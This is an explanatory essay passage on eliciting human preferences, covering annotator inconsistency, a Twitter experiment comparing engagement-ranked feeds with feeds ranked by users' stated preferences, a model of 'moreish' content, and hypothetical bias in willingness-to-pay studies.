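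If people do construct a preference while answering, the correct answer could be their first, their latest, their most common, or the one they would give after more thought. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice depends on why the answer changed, and that a machine should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness. An earlier study described by Hess and colleagues gives some support for preferring later answers. People in the study repeatedly put a price on unfamiliar goods. Their first valuations were inconsistent and depended on the prices the researchers had suggested, but both problems disappeared after several rounds.

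Researchers can also keep the variation instead of looking for one answer. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time across different wordings and days, Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to record a weak preference for A. That is probably enough for an assistant choosing someone's lunch. It is less satisfactory for allocating kidneys, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, because the patients care which of them is chosen, even though the person choosing may be nearly indifferent.

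Much of what people say is stable, so preferences can still be measured even though some are constructed. People gave the same answer to the easy kidney pairs about 99% of the time over two weeks. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related views. A developer could rely on judgments that show these signs, and reword or drop the questions that produce the rest.

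Dropping inconsistent people is riskier. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results and doesn't just add noise. But the people removed may have had different values from those who stayed. In the kidney studies, the less consistent people tended to weigh more features. Keeping only consistent annotators could therefore train a model mostly on people who follow simple rules.

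## Ranking posts by what users click or by what they say

The kidney studies compared people's answers with one another, but on social media, researchers can also compare answers with behavior. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the number of new posts on Twitter (now X) at about 400 million a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. The company's goal of keeping users entertained is too vague to determine which post to show next. Platforms therefore rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to react to a post or spend time on it. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

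Ranking posts by what users click is passive inference on a huge scale, and it treats engagement as a revealed preference. Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more than stated ones, partly because what people say may not predict what they do. But people click on things they wish they hadn't seen.

### The Twitter experiment

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's algorithm showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed reflects whom the person chose to follow but does not use predictions of engagement.

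Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also said which way the tweet leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed their feelings about the left and the right. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it (yes, no or indifferent). Participants completed 1,730 surveys in total, and some people took part several times.

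Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political sides, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. In the paper's 2023 preprint, 62% of political tweets in the engagement feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 44% were hostile to the other side, compared with 37%.

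Overall, people wanted 65% of the tweets in the engagement feed and 63% of those in the chronological feed. But they said no to more of the political tweets in the engagement feed (22%) than in the chronological one (16%). They still said yes to 56% of the political tweets the algorithm picked, so engagement was a mediocre but not useless guide to what they wanted.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement feed makes people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, the feed that increases time spent is not the one people say they prefer. But Milli and colleagues compared people's answers with the algorithm's selections and did not record what each participant clicked. The algorithm may have picked some unwanted tweets because it wrongly predicted that the person would engage with them.

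### Ranking by users' own answers

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 per person. They scored each tweet 1 for a yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for a no, kept the ten with the highest scores, and broke ties at random. In a variant, they subtracted half a point from tweets hostile to the other political side. The penalty is too small to move a wanted tweet below one the person was indifferent to, so it only breaks ties. The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

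| | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader wants tweets like these | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The stated-preference feed was much less angry than the engagement feed, though slightly angrier than the chronological one. The large gain in the last row was expected, because the researchers chose the tweets using the same answers they then used to measure the result. The gain doesn't show that people would be happier with such a feed after a month.

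The calmer feed was also more one-sided, with the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest from the other side. Hostility fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side barely fell, from 34% of political tweets in the engagement feed to 33%. People apparently minded hostility only when it was aimed at their own side. The engagement algorithm, by contrast, had doubled the share of right-leaning political tweets that left-leaning users saw, from 8% to 16%.

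Breaking ties against hostile tweets cut attacks on the other side to 17% without lowering stated preference. This worked because people said they wanted nearly two thirds of the tweets, so a typical person wanted more tweets than the ten places could hold. Their answers ruled out the tweets they didn't want, but the ranking needed another rule to choose among the rest. In this variant, the researchers based that rule on their own view that hostility is bad.

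A one-sided feed may be a success if the aim is to give people what they ask for. But if the aim includes a healthy public debate, measuring individual preferences is not enough, whether they are stated or revealed. Users were also asked about one tweet at a time, and someone could say yes to each of ten attacks on the other party and still not want a feed made up of them.

The evidence on the stated-preference feed is preliminary. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the tweets they could choose from. Civil tweets from the other side may have been rare in that pool. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The effects on readers' feelings may not last, since a study of Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking algorithm for up to three months had no significant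 effect on hostility between parties.

Platforms can't survey everyone about everything, so they train models to predict survey answers and use these predictions in the ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop with experts from seven platforms, who agreed that adding them can bring users back more often. If so, survey answers contain information about what people want that engagement data lacks.

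### Likes, reposts and replies

Engagement covers many actions, and some are better evidence of what people want than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They used a language model to identify which of these values each post expressed, then looked at which posts from followed accounts the algorithm promoted.

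Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

People's own likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. Yet Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a platform counts these replies as interest, it will show people more posts they disagree with.

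Epstein and colleagues think this loop could explain the mismatch, but they haven't tested it causally. Their data on replies are also thin, since they had 961 acts of engagement from 149 people and only about 7% of engagement was replies. If they are right, much of the problem lies in how the platform interprets behavior. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the platform has the wrong grounding function, because it interprets an objection as a request to see more. A designer could correct that without asking users anything.

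### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

Other behavior misleads even when the platform reads it correctly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

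In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. A post gives the considered side a benefit of $v$ for as long as it wants more, and after each post it still wants more with probability $q$. Reading a post also uses time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. With probability $p$, a post triggers the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. The average net benefit $U$ and the average number of posts $T$ in a session are

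$$U = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term of each formula covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers those the user read after having had enough, each of which wastes $W$. If $U$ would be negative, the considered side stays away from the platform, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose $W = 1$ and a platform tries three changes to its content:

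| Content | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Posts per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

All three changes lengthen the session from two posts to five. One of them more than doubles the user's benefit, and the other two reduce it. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. The last row involves no impulsive behavior and describes something like a series of long tutorials where one short video would have been enough.

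If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions grow to six posts at $p = 0.8$, where the user's benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point the user quits. So a platform that maximizes session length in this way will stop at $p = 0.8$, where the user gains nothing from being there.

Moreish content can be good for users, because posts that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If $v$ rises with $p$, for example as $3 + 2p$, the benefit rises from 4 at $p = 0$ to 5 at $p = 0.5$, then falls back to 4 at $p = 0.75$. This user would be worse off with no tempting content than with a moderate amount.

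The platform in this model tries to make users happy, so the harm comes from misreading their behavior rather than from greed. But the model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit it to data from a platform. It also assumes that only the benefit to a user's considered side counts. Someone who watches silly videos to unwind, then says in a survey that they would rather see documentaries, may be describing the person they would like to be.

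### When people overstate what they want

Economists have measured how unreliable stated preferences can be by asking people what they would pay for something, then comparing the answers with what people pay when the purchase is real. They call the difference hypothetical bias.

To find out what people would really pay, researchers often use a lottery. The person names the most they would pay, and the researchers draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the person has to buy at the drawn price. This gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who values a mug at $10 but names $15 might have to buy it for $12, and if they name $8, they could miss the chance to buy it for $9.

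Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The gap was larger for more valuable products and for specialty goods, probably because a hypothetical purchase doesn't use any of the person's budget, which matters more when the price is high. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons from 50 papers, found a much larger gap, with hypothetical amounts averaging about 3.2 times the real ones. The two reviews cover different studies, and a few extreme cases can pull up an average of ratios, so it isn't safe to use either figure to correct answers to a new question.

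The way researchers ask also affects how accurate the answers are. Indirect methods have people choose among products with different features and prices, much like a comparison query, and researchers infer from the choices what people would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the bias was about ten percentage points higher for indirect methods than for direct questions. Many marketing experts expect the opposite. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, also list choice experiments among the features that help reduce the gap. So we can't say in general that choosing between options gives more accurate values than naming a price.

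Two of the three other remedies on Penn and Hu's list are making the answer consequential, by telling people that it may affect a real decision, and cheap talk, a warning before the question that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20% on average, though results vary. A 20% reduction would roughly cancel a 21% overstatement, but if people stated 3.2 times what they would actually pay, they would still state about 2.6 times that amount.

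The third remedy is to ask people how sure they are of their answer and count a "yes" only above some level of certainty. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (2023) points out that researchers can move this cutoff to fit the size of the bias, which they can't do with cheap talk. But they need some real purchases to compare with in order to choose the right cutoff.

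If people exaggerate everything by 21%, the order of their preferences stays the same. But the bias differs between kinds of goods, so the order can change. Suppose someone values a celebrity story at 10 and a long investigation at 9, and overstates the first by 10% and the second by 30%. Their stated values are 11 and 11.7, which reverses the order. None of these studies measured whether people exaggerate their interest in serious posts, but saying "yes, show me more of these" commits them to nothing, just like naming a hypothetical price.

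### Telling errors from conflicting wants

When clicks and answers disagree, the click may be a mistake, the answer may be a mistake, or the person may want different things at different times. Neither clicks nor answers alone can show which explanation is right. Any reward function can fit a person's behavior if we allow for arbitrary errors, and people's answers to close calls change from one day to the next. But each explanation predicts a different reaction when a researcher changes the situation.

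| Explanation | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Error in behavior | A misleading headline gets a click | With an accurate headline, the person stops clicking. Their answer stays the same |
| Error in the statement | Someone asks for documentaries because it sounds good | When the answer decides what they get, they change it |
| Conflicting wants | Someone wants an early night but keeps scrolling | They accept a limit in advance, override it in the evening, and ask for it again the next day |

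Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several signs a platform could look for. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the second row of the earlier table, users want two posts and read five, so they would regret three fifths of their session. The platform could also check how satisfaction changes with session length. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if $p$ is greater than $q$, and eventually rises if $q$ is greater.

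Both of these rely on what people say, so they can be biased in the same ways as other self-reports. Two other signs come from behavior. If many users leave as soon as the platform inserts a pause, impulse was probably keeping them there, although some may leave because the pause annoys them. If sessions get longer while fewer people come back, some people may be deciding on reflection to stay away, though a platform that looked only at session length would mistake this for success.

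A more direct test would combine the two kinds of evidence. Each Monday, people would choose how the platform ranks their feed for the week, and they could switch at any time. Someone who keeps the feed they chose and stays satisfied with it probably meant what they said, and their earlier clicks were a poorer guide to what they wanted. Someone who switches after a day and never goes back probably overstated how much they wanted the feed they first chose. Someone who switches every evening but chooses the original feed again every Monday has a real conflict about what they want.

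Milli and colleagues' experiment can't separate these cases, because it surveyed people about a feed at one moment and never gave them the feed they had asked for. Even a perfect test would show only that the last person wants both feeds at different times, not which of the two the platform should serve. The platform could ask them, preferably when they aren't in the middle of a session.
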